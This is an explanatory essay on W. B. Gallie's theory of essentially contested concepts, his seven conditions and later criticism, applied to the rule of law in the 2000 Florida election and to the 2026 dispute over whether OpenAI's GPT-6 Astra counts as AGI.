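# Essentially contested concepts: Gallie's test and the disputes over "AGI", "AI safety" and "alignment"

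## Gallie's 1956 paper and its seven conditions

An essentially contested concept is one whose proper use inevitably involves endless but genuine disputes about that use. Art, democracy and social justice are the usual examples. Two people can agree on every fact about how a country holds its elections and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because they disagree about what matters most in making a country democratic. The idea began in philosophy and spread into political science and law. It also bears on newer disputes, such as what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's.

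The term comes from W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts*, which he read to the Aristotelian Society, a philosophical society, in London in March 1956. Gallie (1912–1998) was born near Glasgow and held chairs at Keele, Belfast and Cambridge. According to The Independent's *Obituary*, he thought this paper was among his best work.

Gallie starts with two arguments about a picture. If one person says that the artist used oils and another says tempera, they presumably agree on what both words mean, and examining the paint will settle the matter. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they probably don't agree on how to use "work of art". People use such words in different ways, and no single use stands out as the standard one. "Democracy" serves somewhat different functions for rival political parties, as "Christian doctrine" does for different sects. Even after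 everybody has noticed this, each side continues to maintain that its own use is the correct or primary one, and to give reasons.

Gallie claims that "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" sustain disputes over certain concepts, even though no argument can resolve them. In practical life, people usually attribute such a stalemate to a clash of interests or tastes and dismiss the arguments as rationalisation. When philosophers can't stop arguing, the usual explanation is some deep metaphysical urge. Gallie accepts that both explanations are sometimes right, but thinks neither has to be right for disputes over these concepts.

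### The championship

To show how that could be, he invents a sport something like skittles, in which players only bowl at a set of objects. Play is continuous, with no season or final. A team presumably has to hit the targets a minimum number of times, but points don't decide anything, and there are no official judges. The champions are whichever team plays best.

The spectators decide which team is champion, so far as anyone does. Each team has a core of loyal supporters and tries to win over uncommitted spectators by the quality of its play and also, Gallie adds, by the loudness of its loyal supporters' applause. At any given time one team has the largest and noisiest following, and everyone can agree that it is the "effective" champion. Supporters of the other teams still call their own side the true champions, or morally the champions, because they believe it plays the game best.

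Each team also has its own style. One relies entirely on fast bowling, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. So the teams compete both for the title and over the standard spectators should use to award it.

Gallie draws five conditions from this. The concept must be appraisive (I), meaning that people who apply it credit somebody with a valued achievement as well as describing them, as when they call a team "the champions". The achievement must also be internally complex (II), even though people value it as a whole. Every ball bowled has some direction and height as well as speed, even if the fast team's supporters say little about them.

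Since the achievement has several parts, people can describe its worth in several ways (III). Some may rank speed above direction and others the reverse, and neither ranking is absurd before anyone has tried them out.

Openness (IV) requires that the achievement be of a kind that changes considerably as circumstances change, in ways nobody can prescribe or predict beforehand. Some alleys and some kinds of light suit the fast bowlers, for example, and there their supporters can say that the team has shown what speed bowling really is. On a bad alley the team has to adapt, perhaps by lowering its targets, and if it bowls well its supporters can say that it has shown what speed can do in poor conditions. Both are good grounds for acclaiming the same team, and nobody could have specified either in advance.

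The last of the five is that people use the concept both aggressively and defensively (V). Each side knows that others contest its use, has at least some understanding of their criteria, and maintains its own use against theirs. Two groups that used the same word differently without knowing of each other would not meet this condition.

Gallie explains in a footnote why complexity and rival descriptions are not enough to make a concept essentially contested. People can sort a collection of stones by weight or by colour, and it would be silly to fight over the order unless some particular purpose favoured one. A fight makes sense when they are ranking a valued achievement, because the ranking affects what people admire and try to persuade others to admire. Experience might still show that one ranking persuades everybody, but openness makes that unlikely, since future conditions may bring out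 virtues in a style that looks finished today. Gallie suspects, but does not prove, that no purely descriptive concept is complex, variously describable and open in this sense, which matters for any word that some people use as praise and others use as a technical label.

The championship is an imperfect model even of what Gallie wanted it to illustrate. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a doctoral dissertation on Gallie's thesis, points out that nobody in the story disputes what a championship is. The spectators all agree that the title belongs to the team that plays best, and on what goes into a throw. They disagree only about how much each element counts. With a concept like social justice, people may also disagree about what the elements are.

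### Why five conditions were not enough

A sceptic could accept everything so far and still call the contest a muddle. On this view, one team is trying to bowl fast and another is trying to bowl straight. Both aims are legitimate, and the supporters quarrel only because they have given them the same name. Gallie considers replying that nobody would call a team "the champions" without believing that it was better than the others at the same game. But he sees that this reply fails, because the belief that they are all playing the same game may itself be the delusion.

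Gallie therefore adds conditions VI and VII to the five that define an essentially contested concept. These two justify continuing to use such a concept, and so distinguish it from a word that merely confuses two ideas.

Condition VI is descent from an exemplar. Suppose everybody still accepts the play of some past team, or line of teams, as the way to play the game, and every present team developed its style by imitating and adapting that play. The old team's bowling was complex, so naturally some admirers fastened on its speed and others on its accuracy. They are all trying to carry on the old team's way of playing, but that cannot mean copying it throw for throw, because circumstances have changed. Each side can point to facts which suggest that it is the true heir, and there is no general principle for deciding between them.

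Condition VII requires it to be probable, or at least plausible, that continuous competition between the rival uses sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as circumstances allow. The fast team and the accurate team would hardly have become so good if they had not been trying to win supporters from each other. This gives all the teams together a reason to keep contesting the title, though it does not show that any of them is right.

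Gallie notices that this resembles a familiar account of science, in which theories improve by competing. But scientists have acknowledged general methods for choosing between hypotheses, so most theories are decisively defeated sooner or later, whereas essentially contested concepts never are. He also calls his defence "conditional in the extreme", because competition might ruin the activity it was meant to improve, or might improve it but do too much harm elsewhere. If the skittles players and their supporters neglected their proper business until they were all poor, or split into savage political camps, nobody would think better bowling worth it.

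Pennanen sorts the seven conditions into three groups: I to IV describe a kind of concept, V describes a way of using it, and VI and VII describe the circumstances in which that use makes sense. This is more helpful than the common practice of listing all seven as features of a concept. On this reading, deciding whether a word is essentially contested requires looking not only at its meaning but also at who is arguing, what they think they have inherited, and whether the argument improves it. Later writers have criticized conditions VI and VII the most.

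### Democracy, art and the imperfect fit

Gallie's fullest political example is democracy. He sets aside arguments about whether a particular practice is democratic, and arguments from political theory about which arrangements will produce democratic results. He finds a more basic use of "democracy" beneath both, which expresses approval of a set of political aspirations. These centre on a demand for more equality, or at least an end to gross inequality.

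In that use the word is certainly appraisive (I). Gallie thinks that it has become the leading term of political praise over the previous century and a half, while liberty has lost ground. For complexity and rival descriptions (II and III) he offers three accounts of what democracy primarily means:

- the power of the majority of citizens to choose and remove governments, which in larger communities seems to need competing parties;
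- the equality of all citizens, whatever their race, creed or sex, in being able to reach positions of political leadership;
- the continuous active participation of citizens in political life at every level.

Equality and participation come in degrees, so people can rank them differently. Gallie denies that the power to remove a government is an absolute requirement of democracy, though it looks more like one than the other two do. If it were, the Western liberal account would have won the dispute. He asks the reader to suppose a society with a great deal of equal access and participation, whose government might well respond to changes in popular opinion without a secret ballot or rival parties. He thinks Westerners who treat free elections as the essence of democracy have mistaken an important truth about how democracy grew up in the West for a truth about democracy everywhere. This is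 probably the most disputable step in the example. Readers who think that responsiveness without the power of removal is just benevolent rule will not accept it, though they are then taking a side in the dispute Gallie is describing.

Democracy is open (IV) because people raise and lower their democratic targets as circumstances change, and judge achievements accordingly. Gallie thinks it hardly needs discussion that people use the word aggressively and defensively (V). The exemplar (VI) is a long tradition of demands, revolts and reforms directed against inequality, or perhaps several independent but sufficiently similar traditions. This exemplar is vague, but Gallie argues that its vagueness has not weakened its influence, and he points to how many different movements claim the French Revolution as their inspiration.

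Gallie hesitates over condition VII. He asks whether competition between rival uses of "democracy" will bring the democratic tradition to its best development or help to inflame conflicts between groups and nations that already have plenty of other causes. He says that it is not the job of his analysis to predict which. So by his own account, democracy, the concept most readers now associate with his theory, meets six of the conditions, but he never establishes that it meets the seventh.

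With art, the difficulty comes earlier, at condition VI. "Art" is mainly, if not exclusively, a term of praise. Critics have variously emphasized the work itself, the audience's response, the artist's aim, the tradition or the communication between artist and audience, and nobody can say in advance which new forms will come to count as art. But art descends from many traditions, often quite independent of one another. Gallie admits that he cannot apply condition VI "simply or directly" here. He settles for the looser claim that in any intelligent discussion of art, one can fairly easily see which tradition or traditions the speakers are treating as their exemplar. This weakens the condition, because the exemplar was supposed to guarantee that everyone was arguing about the same thing. If different speakers may bring different exemplars, that guarantee is lost, at least between people from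 separate traditions.

Gallie's other two examples also fit the conditions imperfectly. A "Christian life" comes closest to meeting all seven, but he wonders whether Christians must use the phrase against one another or have only happened to do so. Social justice seems to have only two descriptions, one in which people get what they merit and another in which those who cooperate share what they need for a worthwhile life.

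Gallie says that none of his four examples fits his conditions exactly. He asks whether each fits closely enough that its contestedness wholly or largely explains how people use the word in actual arguments. The test is therefore a matter of judgment, since a concept can miss a condition and still belong to the group, and Gallie never says how many conditions it may miss or by how much.

### Changing sides for a reason

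One objection is that if no principle can decide between the rival uses, it is unclear how the two sides are reasoning with each other at all. Gallie first replies that this objection wrongly assumes an argument is rational only if it could eventually win everyone's agreement. He regards that as a sophisticated philosophical demand, which is not among the ordinary criteria people use to judge whether someone has justified a view.

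Gallie's positive argument returns to the skittles alley. He imagines three teams, the second of which plays in a style midway between the other two. A wavering supporter of the second team already half appreciates what the first team does well. Then a particular performance by the first team, or a shrewd remark from one of its supporters, helps him see much more fully how that team carries on what he has always admired in the exemplar, and he changes sides. The same performance shakes the second team's other supporters a little, and they now expect their own side to answer it. The third team's style is further from the first team's, and its supporters merely take notice.

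So the same evidence persuades different people to different degrees, and those it fails to convert can still recognise its force. Given what the waverer already knew and his reasons for supporting his old team, his change of side is justified, not just psychologically predictable. This is how Gallie distinguishes intellectually respectable conversions from purely emotional or sinister ones. He gives no political example, but one is easy to imagine. Someone who has always seen democracy mainly as the power to vote governments out might watch a town run its affairs through open assemblies, and come to think that participation was what they had valued in the democratic tradition all along. A firm believer in competitive elections could find the same assemblies impressive without changing their mind.

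Gallie concedes that the waverer would not be justified in moving if he could remain uncommitted indefinitely, but thinks people often can't, because they have to act with one side or another. He also grants that the disputants' choices rest on underlying differences of attitude that cannot be justified logically. Why speed first appealed to one person and accuracy to another is a question for psychology or history.

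Pennanen finds it rather artificial to arrange styles along a line, with one team halfway between two others, and it is hard to say what would put one conception of democracy halfway between two others. But the main point, that individual moves within an endless dispute can be more or less rational, seems to survive without the line. It requires only that people on several sides can agree that a consideration is relevant while weighing it differently. The point is fairly modest, since it does not follow that any side is right.

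### What recognition would change

Finally, Gallie asks what would happen if the parties came to see that their concept was essentially contested. Under condition V, they already know that they have opponents. They would also have to recognise that having opponents is an essential part of the activity, and that those opponents will not go away.

Gallie hoped that arguments would improve once people recognized that the concept they were disputing was essentially contested. Someone who recognizes this has reason to treat rival uses as a permanent source of useful criticism, where before they might have underestimated them by dismissing them as perverse or mad. In the revised version he published in a 1964 book, which Pennanen compares closely with the original, Gallie added that moderates on each side could then agree on the real issue between them and disown the fanatics in both camps.

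Gallie also considers the possibility that recognising the contest could lead to violence. People who believe that they will eventually convert everyone have a motive to keep talking. If they learn that they never will, they may decide to "cut the cackle", as he puts it, and get rid of their opponents instead. He doubts that the false hope was doing much good, since anyone who will reason only while they expect total victory was never very reasonable, and evil men prefer quick victories anyway. He adds that such violence would be a possible effect of recognising the contest but never a justified response to it, so it has no logical bearing on his analysis.

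Pennanen asks why only the bad consequences should be irrelevant, when Gallie counts the good ones in favour of continued competition. Gallie has a partial answer, because he says beforehand that he is describing what a reasonable person would be justified in doing, not predicting what people will do. But condition VII depends on how competition actually affects the thing people are competing over, and judging that would require knowing how often people respond reasonably when they learn that a concept is essentially contested.

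## How to tell an essentially contested concept from a confused or ambiguous one

Gallie's label has been used much more widely than his conditions. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron searched a database of law reviews for *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* and found the label applied to more than forty concepts, including bankruptcy, boycott, motherhood and textuality. Many of the writers seemed to mean only that people argue about the word a great deal and show no sign of stopping, which reduces "essentially" to an intensifier. Waldron was still correcting this mistake nearly twenty years later, in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept* (2021).

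Several of Gallie's critics argue that he never showed how to tell essentially contested concepts from confused ones. Their objections can also be used to check whether a concept is essentially contested. The checks are whether the parties share one concept, whether they disagree about its core, whether the concept itself keeps the dispute going, and whether anything makes it a single dispute, as Gallie wanted his exemplar to do.

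### One concept or two?

People can share an idea and still disagree about it, and the usual explanation is that they share a concept (the general idea) but defend different conceptions of it (particular readings). John Rawls introduced the distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Ronald Dworkin made it popular. Dworkin imagines a group whose members agree on many standard cases of unfairness and use them as benchmarks for controversial ones, but hold different theories of what makes any of them unfair. Steven Lukes treated power similarly. On his account, everyone can agree that having power over people involves affecting them against their interests, but they disagree about what those interests are.

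None of this shows whether two particular people share a concept, since they may be using one word for two ideas. Chalmers proposes a test for this in *Verbal Disputes*. When two people disagree over a sentence and one word in it is the suspected cause, they stop using that word. They then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original disagreement. Roughly, it was part of that disagreement if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree on the original sentence. If they find such a sentence, and their disagreement over it isn't itself about words, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If they can't find one, it probably was.

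Chalmers takes his first example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping it between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Once both sides have said where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, they have nothing left to argue about. Free will is a harder case. One person says freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of your choices. Chalmers would call these "freedom₁" and "freedom₂" and ask what the two people still disagree about. If only one of them thinks moral responsibility requires freedom₂, they have found something worth arguing about. If they agree on how much responsibility each kind of freedom makes possible, and on how valuable each is, they were probably arguing about a word.

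An exception would be a language whose only moral word was "good", where barring that word would leave people unable to state a genuine moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare in English and involve only especially basic concepts. He also points out that some verbal disputes matter a great deal. Whether somebody has kept a contract, or whether an act counts as "torture", may depend on what a word means, and distinguishing two senses of the word won't settle the practical question.

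The result for "democracy" supports Gallie only partly. Two people barred from using the word may still disagree about whether citizens must be able to vote out a government that already responds to them, so their dispute wasn't only about what the word means. But the remaining disagreement may be an ordinary one about values, which they could have had without mentioning democracy. The test is good at detecting ambiguity, but it can't show that a concept is essentially contested, because many substantive disputes that don't involve such a concept would also pass.

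### The core or the borderline?

Nearly every word has borderline cases. Some colours are neither clearly blue nor clearly green, but people who disagree about those can still agree on what plain blue looks like. Waldron contrasts this with democracy, where people have no agreed central example. They may disagree about marginal cases, such as Kuwait and Malaysia in his account, but they also disagree about the United States. Some think that if the United States isn't a democracy then nothing is. Others think it a poor example because of its low turnout, its judges' power to overrule legislation and how little real power its worst-off members have.

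A second difference is whether a definition can settle the dispute. Van der Burg (2016), in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept*, borrows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. People may argue about whether bicycles and roller skates count as vehicles, but once someone with authority has ruled on them, there is no reason to continue until a new case comes up, such as a skateboard. If the same authority ruled that "democracy" means competitive elections, people who care more about participation would say that the ruling had left out the important part. One useful test for a disputed word is therefore whether the losing side would accept a stipulated definition as settling the matter.

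In practice the difference is one of degree. Van der Burg gives the examples of "negligence", which rests indirectly on an ideal of good care, and "secret elections", which rests indirectly on one of democracy. Statutes and courts have defined both terms so fully that lawyers rarely need to go back to those ideals, though a new medical technology could make that necessary. A word can also have both unclear borderline cases and a disputed central meaning, as "AGI" may.

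### Does the concept keep the dispute going?

People may argue about a word's core meaning for generations for reasons that have little to do with the word. Political conflicts are often about money, power and interests, and the parties use whatever terms suit them. *Eccentrically Contested Concepts* (Clarke, 1979), for example, discusses an exchange in which Lukes called power an essentially contested concept and K. I. Macdonald replied that the dispute was between rival values and perspectives, not within the concept. People with different politics describe power differently, but they also describe many other things differently.

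Clarke distinguished "contested" from "contestable", which other writers were using interchangeably. Calling a concept contested reports that people are arguing over it, which anybody can observe, while calling it contestable claims that something about the concept causes the argument, and that claim needs a defence. Van der Burg calls a concept essentially contestable if it meets Gallie's first four conditions, and essentially contested if people are also arguing about it. A contestable concept may go uncontested for a while because a society has reached a temporary agreement or because its government doesn't allow open debate.

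Gallie wrote of endless disputes, but nobody can observe that a dispute is endless, only that it hasn't ended yet. The political scientist Arnold Heidenheimer suggested that after communism declined, democracy became a *formerly* essentially contested concept. Van der Burg doubts this, since Americans and Danes still have very different conceptions of democracy, but he doesn't find the suggestion absurd. Endlessness is therefore better understood as a prediction based on the kind of concept in dispute. Van der Burg bases that prediction on ideals, which always contain more than any one formulation can capture, unlike a goal such as winning an Olympic gold medal, where everyone knows exactly what would count as achieving it. Somebody can therefore always point to what the latest formulation of an ideal omits. This is a good reason to expect disputes about justice to return, though it doesn't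 prove that they will.

Pennanen goes further, arguing that none of Gallie's conditions, alone or in any clear combination, guarantees that a dispute will be endless and irresolvable. In 2021 he concluded that attempts to make a firm case for the existence of essentially contested concepts had arguably failed. He gives up the idea that such concepts have a special structure and looks for the source of the contest in what people do with them.

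On Pennanen's "combinatory account", people use a concept to solve a problem that matters greatly to human beings, while trying to persuade others that their way of using it is the best solution. They can start with different concepts, but they have to treat one another's proposals as relevant to one dispute. The essentially contested concept is the broader, unfinished concept that covers all these proposals. The same word can therefore be essentially contested in one setting and not in another. Finding out which requires studying the actual dispute as well as the concept, and Pennanen says he has not done this for any particular case. His account is easier to defend than Gallie's, but it lets the people in a dispute partly decide whether they are having one dispute or several. They could decide to treat two unrelated questions as one and still be confused.

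### Is there a real exemplar?

Gallie answered the charge of confusion by pointing to the shared exemplar, but this seems to lead to a dilemma. If the exemplar is definite enough to fix what the word means, people could consult it and end the dispute. If it isn't, each side can take a different part of it, and they are then discussing different things. The philosopher Ernest Gellner raised the first problem, complaining that Gallie wrote as though a fully determinate and uncontested concept lay hidden behind every contested one.

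Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, replies by reading Gallie as offering a theory of how certain words refer. He compares them with "water" as Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke understood it. On their view, people attach the word to some samples, and it then applies to anything of the same kind, even if nobody yet knows any chemistry. "Christianity" works similarly, except that people attach it to an early stage of a tradition, which includes the Bible, the life of Jesus and the first churches, and it now applies to whatever is the *heir* of that stage. This early stage is the exemplar, and it fixes what the argument is about without supplying a definition that could end it. In Evnine's deliberately simplified example, the Christian Right and the Christian Left in the United States can accept the same books of the Bible, while one gives more weight to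 Leviticus and the other to the Sermon on the Mount.

The other half of the dilemma, that there are simply two traditions with a common beginning, is harder to escape. Evnine accepts this as a description, but says that it leaves open who inherits the name, the institutions and the authority of the past. He imagines two children who both claim their parents' cow. They might agree about everything that happened in the family and still disagree about who should get the cow. A religious or artistic tradition differs from the cow in that no court can award it. Evidence still counts, because a historian may be able to show that the feature one side relies on was minor at the time.

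I think this is the best available defence of the exemplar, but it changes the theory a good deal. Contests become "endemic" instead of essential, since a tradition could in principle have only one claimant. Fewer concepts also qualify. Evnine keeps Christianity and art, and accepts democracy only as the name of a historical movement. He thinks most writers who apply the label to social justice, freedom or power are describing something else. Van der Burg instead drops the exemplar and relies on a shared ideal to unify the concept. That lets social justice back in, but it requires an account of when two people are pursuing the same ideal.

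### Being right in a contest nobody can win

If no argument can settle a contest, it may seem dishonest, or at least odd, to keep insisting that one's own side is right. The philosopher John Gray suspected a basic fault in the idea of a contest that inherently nobody can win or lose. Waldron tells philosophers who see no point in arguing without the prospect of victory to "get over it." He imagines an observer asking why he argues so hard for his definition of democracy when he must know that he can't win. He answers that he doesn't expect his opponents to concede, but hopes that his taking part will improve the discussion and everyone's sense of the ideal behind it.

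This explains why someone might keep arguing, but not what would make their view right. Van der Burg comes closer to explaining that. He thinks one conception can have better reasons behind it in a particular setting, even if none is best everywhere. One person, one vote may be the most attractive account of democracy for a state, while participation and accountability matter more in a workplace. Opposing lawyers can each sincerely believe that their reading of a constitution is better while admitting that no argument compels everybody to accept it. He calls this pluralism, as distinct from relativism. Some readings are simply wrong, such as Waldron's example of the view that democracy is a living animal, which he says nobody can defend.

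So someone can consistently say that their use has the better reasons and that reasonable people will go on rejecting it. This is harder to say on Evnine's account, because he thinks there is no objective answer to who is the rightful heir of a tradition. A believer who calls one church the true one would then be trying to claim the inheritance, whatever they thought they were doing.

### When people dispute the label itself

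Van der Burg calls a concept *second-order essentially contested* when some people reasonably regard it as essentially contested and others reasonably deny it. His example is law. Hart and many other legal positivists hold that one can describe what law is in neutral terms, for instance by its sources. If they are right, the concept isn't appraisive and Gallie's theory doesn't apply. Their opponents, such as Lon Fuller and Dworkin, think that nobody can understand law without the ideals it aims at, and they disagree among themselves about those ideals.

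Almost any evaluative word could in theory cause this kind of dispute, since someone can always propose a neutral definition. Somebody could define justice as giving everyone the same amount, but few would think this captures what the word means. The notion is useful only where the neutral reading is a serious contender. In those cases, calling the word essentially contested takes a side, because it assumes that the value-laden reading is correct.

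### The rule of law in Florida

"The rule of law" is more plainly a term of praise than "law" is. Waldron's study of it shows how the checks work on a real dispute. The US presidential election of 2000 depended on Florida, where the Secretary of State, Katherine Harris, certified George W. Bush as the winner by 537 votes. Recounts and lawsuits continued until the US Supreme Court ended the matter in December. Almost everyone involved claimed to be defending the rule of law. Harris called the rule of law the true victor, while her critics said she had undermined it because she had also co-chaired Bush's campaign. Years earlier, the political theorist Judith Shklar had suggested that overuse and ideological abuse had made the phrase meaningless.

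Waldron doesn't use Chalmers's test, but the dispute would pass it. Without the phrase "the rule of law", people would still have disagreed about whether a partisan official should certify an election, whether counters could judge a voter's intention without a precise rule, whether candidates should keep going to court, and how much judges should decide. They also disagreed about the core of the concept, since on all four questions some people saw a model of the rule of law where others saw its opposite. One columnist praised "seeking any court in a storm", while James Baker, speaking for Bush, said that at some point the lawyers had to go home. Waldron separates these disagreements from lawyers' arguments about what a particular Florida statute required.

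It is less clear that the concept was keeping the dispute going. According to a newspaper report that Waldron cites, Baker announced that the rule of law had prevailed when a ruling went his way, but didn't mention the rule of law a few hours later when a higher court contradicted that ruling. Self-interest easily explains this, and Waldron grants that much of the talk may have been self-serving. But he also gives historical evidence that the concept contributed. Aristotle wanted general rules to settle as much as possible in advance, but he also thought that in hard cases the law should choose who decides. Justice Antonin Scalia concluded from Aristotle that judges should have as little discretion as possible, while the legal scholar Lawrence Solum concluded that people should trust in the virtue of judges. Interest probably determined which side most people took in Florida, but the older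 dispute helps to explain why both sides had a respectable argument ready.

Waldron doubts that the rule of law has an exemplar. He suggests that its users are united by a problem that has occupied people for 2,500 years, which is how to make laws rule instead of men. He therefore calls the rule of law a "solution-concept". The separation of powers, strict written rules and judge-made common law are rival proposals for solving the problem, or for doing the best one can if it has no solution. This avoids the dilemma about exemplars, because a shared problem gives people a common subject without containing the answer. But Waldron also says that users of the concept disagree about what is dangerous about human power and which values law would serve by restraining it. The more they disagree about that, the less obvious it is that they share a problem.

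Finally, Waldron holds that anyone who uses the label has to show that the arguing does some good. Gallie expected the benefit to come from rivals who recognise what kind of dispute they are in, but the politicians in Florida spoke as if "the rule of law" had one clear meaning. Waldron thinks they could have improved people's understanding anyway. In his example, someone who equates the rule of law with clear constitutional rules hears another person praise constant litigation in its name, and one of them, or a bystander, comes away with a more complicated view. This is plausible, but the example is imagined, and Waldron names nobody whose understanding changed in this way. He also accepts that such arguments sometimes make things worse.

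## Testing "AGI", and what follows for contracts and laws that use the word

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

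Brockman and Huang both had definitions of AGI available. OpenAI's Charter describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Huang and Nvidia have defined it as a system that gets top-tier scores in professional exams. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang had already said in March that AGI was here, but he was using a test suggested by the podcaster Lex Fridman, whether an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion. Brockman was more careful in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He expected Astra, or the model just before or after it, to "cross most people's AGI threshold", acknowledging that people have different thresholds.

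### Two scores for one model

Part of the September argument was about evidence. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reported two top scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% on the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models. On the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

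People who disagree about how well Astra did can mostly settle the matter by saying which harness they mean, much as Gallie's question of whether the artist used oils or tempera can be settled. Many news reports had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that the site had made the same comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already shown how much the harness matters.

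But people can agree on both scores and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still didn't call it AGI because it doubted how much the games can show, since they have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and the real world doesn't. Someone who preferred the Charter's definition would object instead that puzzle games are the wrong test, because what matters is how much paid work Astra can do.

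The choice of harness is also partly a judgment about how much help an AGI should be allowed. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness.

### Applying the seven conditions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), by a researcher in business innovation, is one of the few works to apply Gallie's ideas to this dispute. It describes general intelligence as appraisive, internally complex, open to revision and used by rivals who know that others contest it. It leaves open whether those rivals share an exemplar, because its argument depends only on the prediction that more evidence about what AI systems can do won't end the disagreement by itself. Applying all seven conditions takes more judgment, and the verdicts that follow are a new application of Gallie's test, not published findings.

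Whether "AGI" is appraisive (I) depends on who is speaking. When the head of the company that built OpenAI's Texas data centre called the town of Abilene "the birthplace of AGI", Huang replied by congratulating OpenAI. Both were treating AGI as an achievement. But a researcher who gives a model cognitive tests may want only to describe it, and people who fear AGI use the word as a warning. In van der Burg's terms, "AGI" may be second-order essentially contested, as he says "law" is, because the neutral reading is also plausible.

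"AGI" much more clearly meets the conditions of complexity (II) and rival descriptions (III). General intelligence involves breadth, level of performance and speed of learning, and perhaps autonomy and economic usefulness too. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework separates breadth from performance. These components can be ranked in different ways without absurdity. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, puts learning efficiency first, while OpenAI's Charter puts economic output first.

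Some evidence supports openness (IV). ARC Prize had expected the number of actions needed to solve a game to keep separating people from machines. Astra proved that wrong, and the foundation is now considering how to test self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Gallie would expect new circumstances to change what people look for, though critics may call this moving the goalposts.

The difficulty is that Gallie's championship never finishes, whereas "AGI has arrived" describes a one-time event. Many people use "AGI" for what van der Burg would call a goal, like an Olympic medal, rather than an ideal. If a later system did everything better than any human, on every measure anyone had proposed, most disputants would have nothing left to argue about. A few would still require consciousness, or a machine that works like a brain. No comparable event could end the dispute about justice. The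 argument over AGI may therefore be long and reasonable but still come to an end.

People use the word aggressively and defensively (V). Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who replied to Huang within hours that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus called the announcement an attempted takeover of a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Huang fits the condition less well because he gave no criteria that others could understand or resist. He also had a commercial reason to post. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and Astra's training run advertises Nvidia's chips. Clarke's distinction matters here because a commercial interest can keep an argument going whatever the concept is like.

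The obvious candidate for an exemplar (VI) is human intelligence. It is complex enough for one side to admire its breadth, another how quickly people learn, and a third the work they do. But people who all accept a human comparison may have different humans in mind. Aguilera Briones lists the median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in a field and the whole population, each of which sets a different threshold. Human intelligence is also closer to a standard of measurement than to an achievement that rival researchers have inherited, as Gallie's teams inherited a way of playing.

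Evnine's version, in which the exemplar is an early stage of a tradition, fits "AGI" better. Brockman told Stratechery that Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence had inspired him. Marcus also uses history to argue about who inherits the name, writing in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that flexibility in the real world has historically been at the centre of what AGI means. It is harder to say which early work counts as the exemplar, because Turing replaced the question of what intelligence is with a conversational test, while the people who popularised "AGI" in the 2000s wanted to distinguish it from programs that did only one thing.

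Condition VII requires the competition to do some good. It has produced better tests, and Chollet's demand for learning efficiency gave developers a target that they might otherwise have ignored. But the competition may also do too much harm elsewhere, as Gallie warned. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. If the race to claim AGI makes it harder to slow down, better definitions would not make up for that harm.

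"AGI" therefore meets II and III, and mostly V, while the other four depend on which use of the word one has in mind.

### Five ways of measuring, and one refusal

Aguilera Briones sorts definitions of AGI into five families by what each counts as the achievement, and adds a sceptical position whose holders refuse to set a threshold. Aguilera Briones doesn't try to settle which definition is right, but takes the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tests it against all six. No particular person made this claim, which Aguilera Briones reconstructed from arguments that were common between 2023 and 2025.

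| Family | What it counts | Example | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on tasks | A composite of common formulations | Certified, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Ability to replace human workers | OpenAI's Charter | Indeterminate without evidence about labour |
| Capability levels | Place on a scale of performance and breadth | DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | Rejected: only "Emerging AGI", the first level |
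| Psychometric | A full profile of human cognitive abilities | Tests adapted from human psychology | Rejected: serious gaps, notably in storing long-term memories |
| Skill acquisition | Efficient learning of unfamiliar tasks | Chollet's ARC tests | Rejected: the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Sceptical | Nothing | The view that rival values divide the definitions | No verdict |

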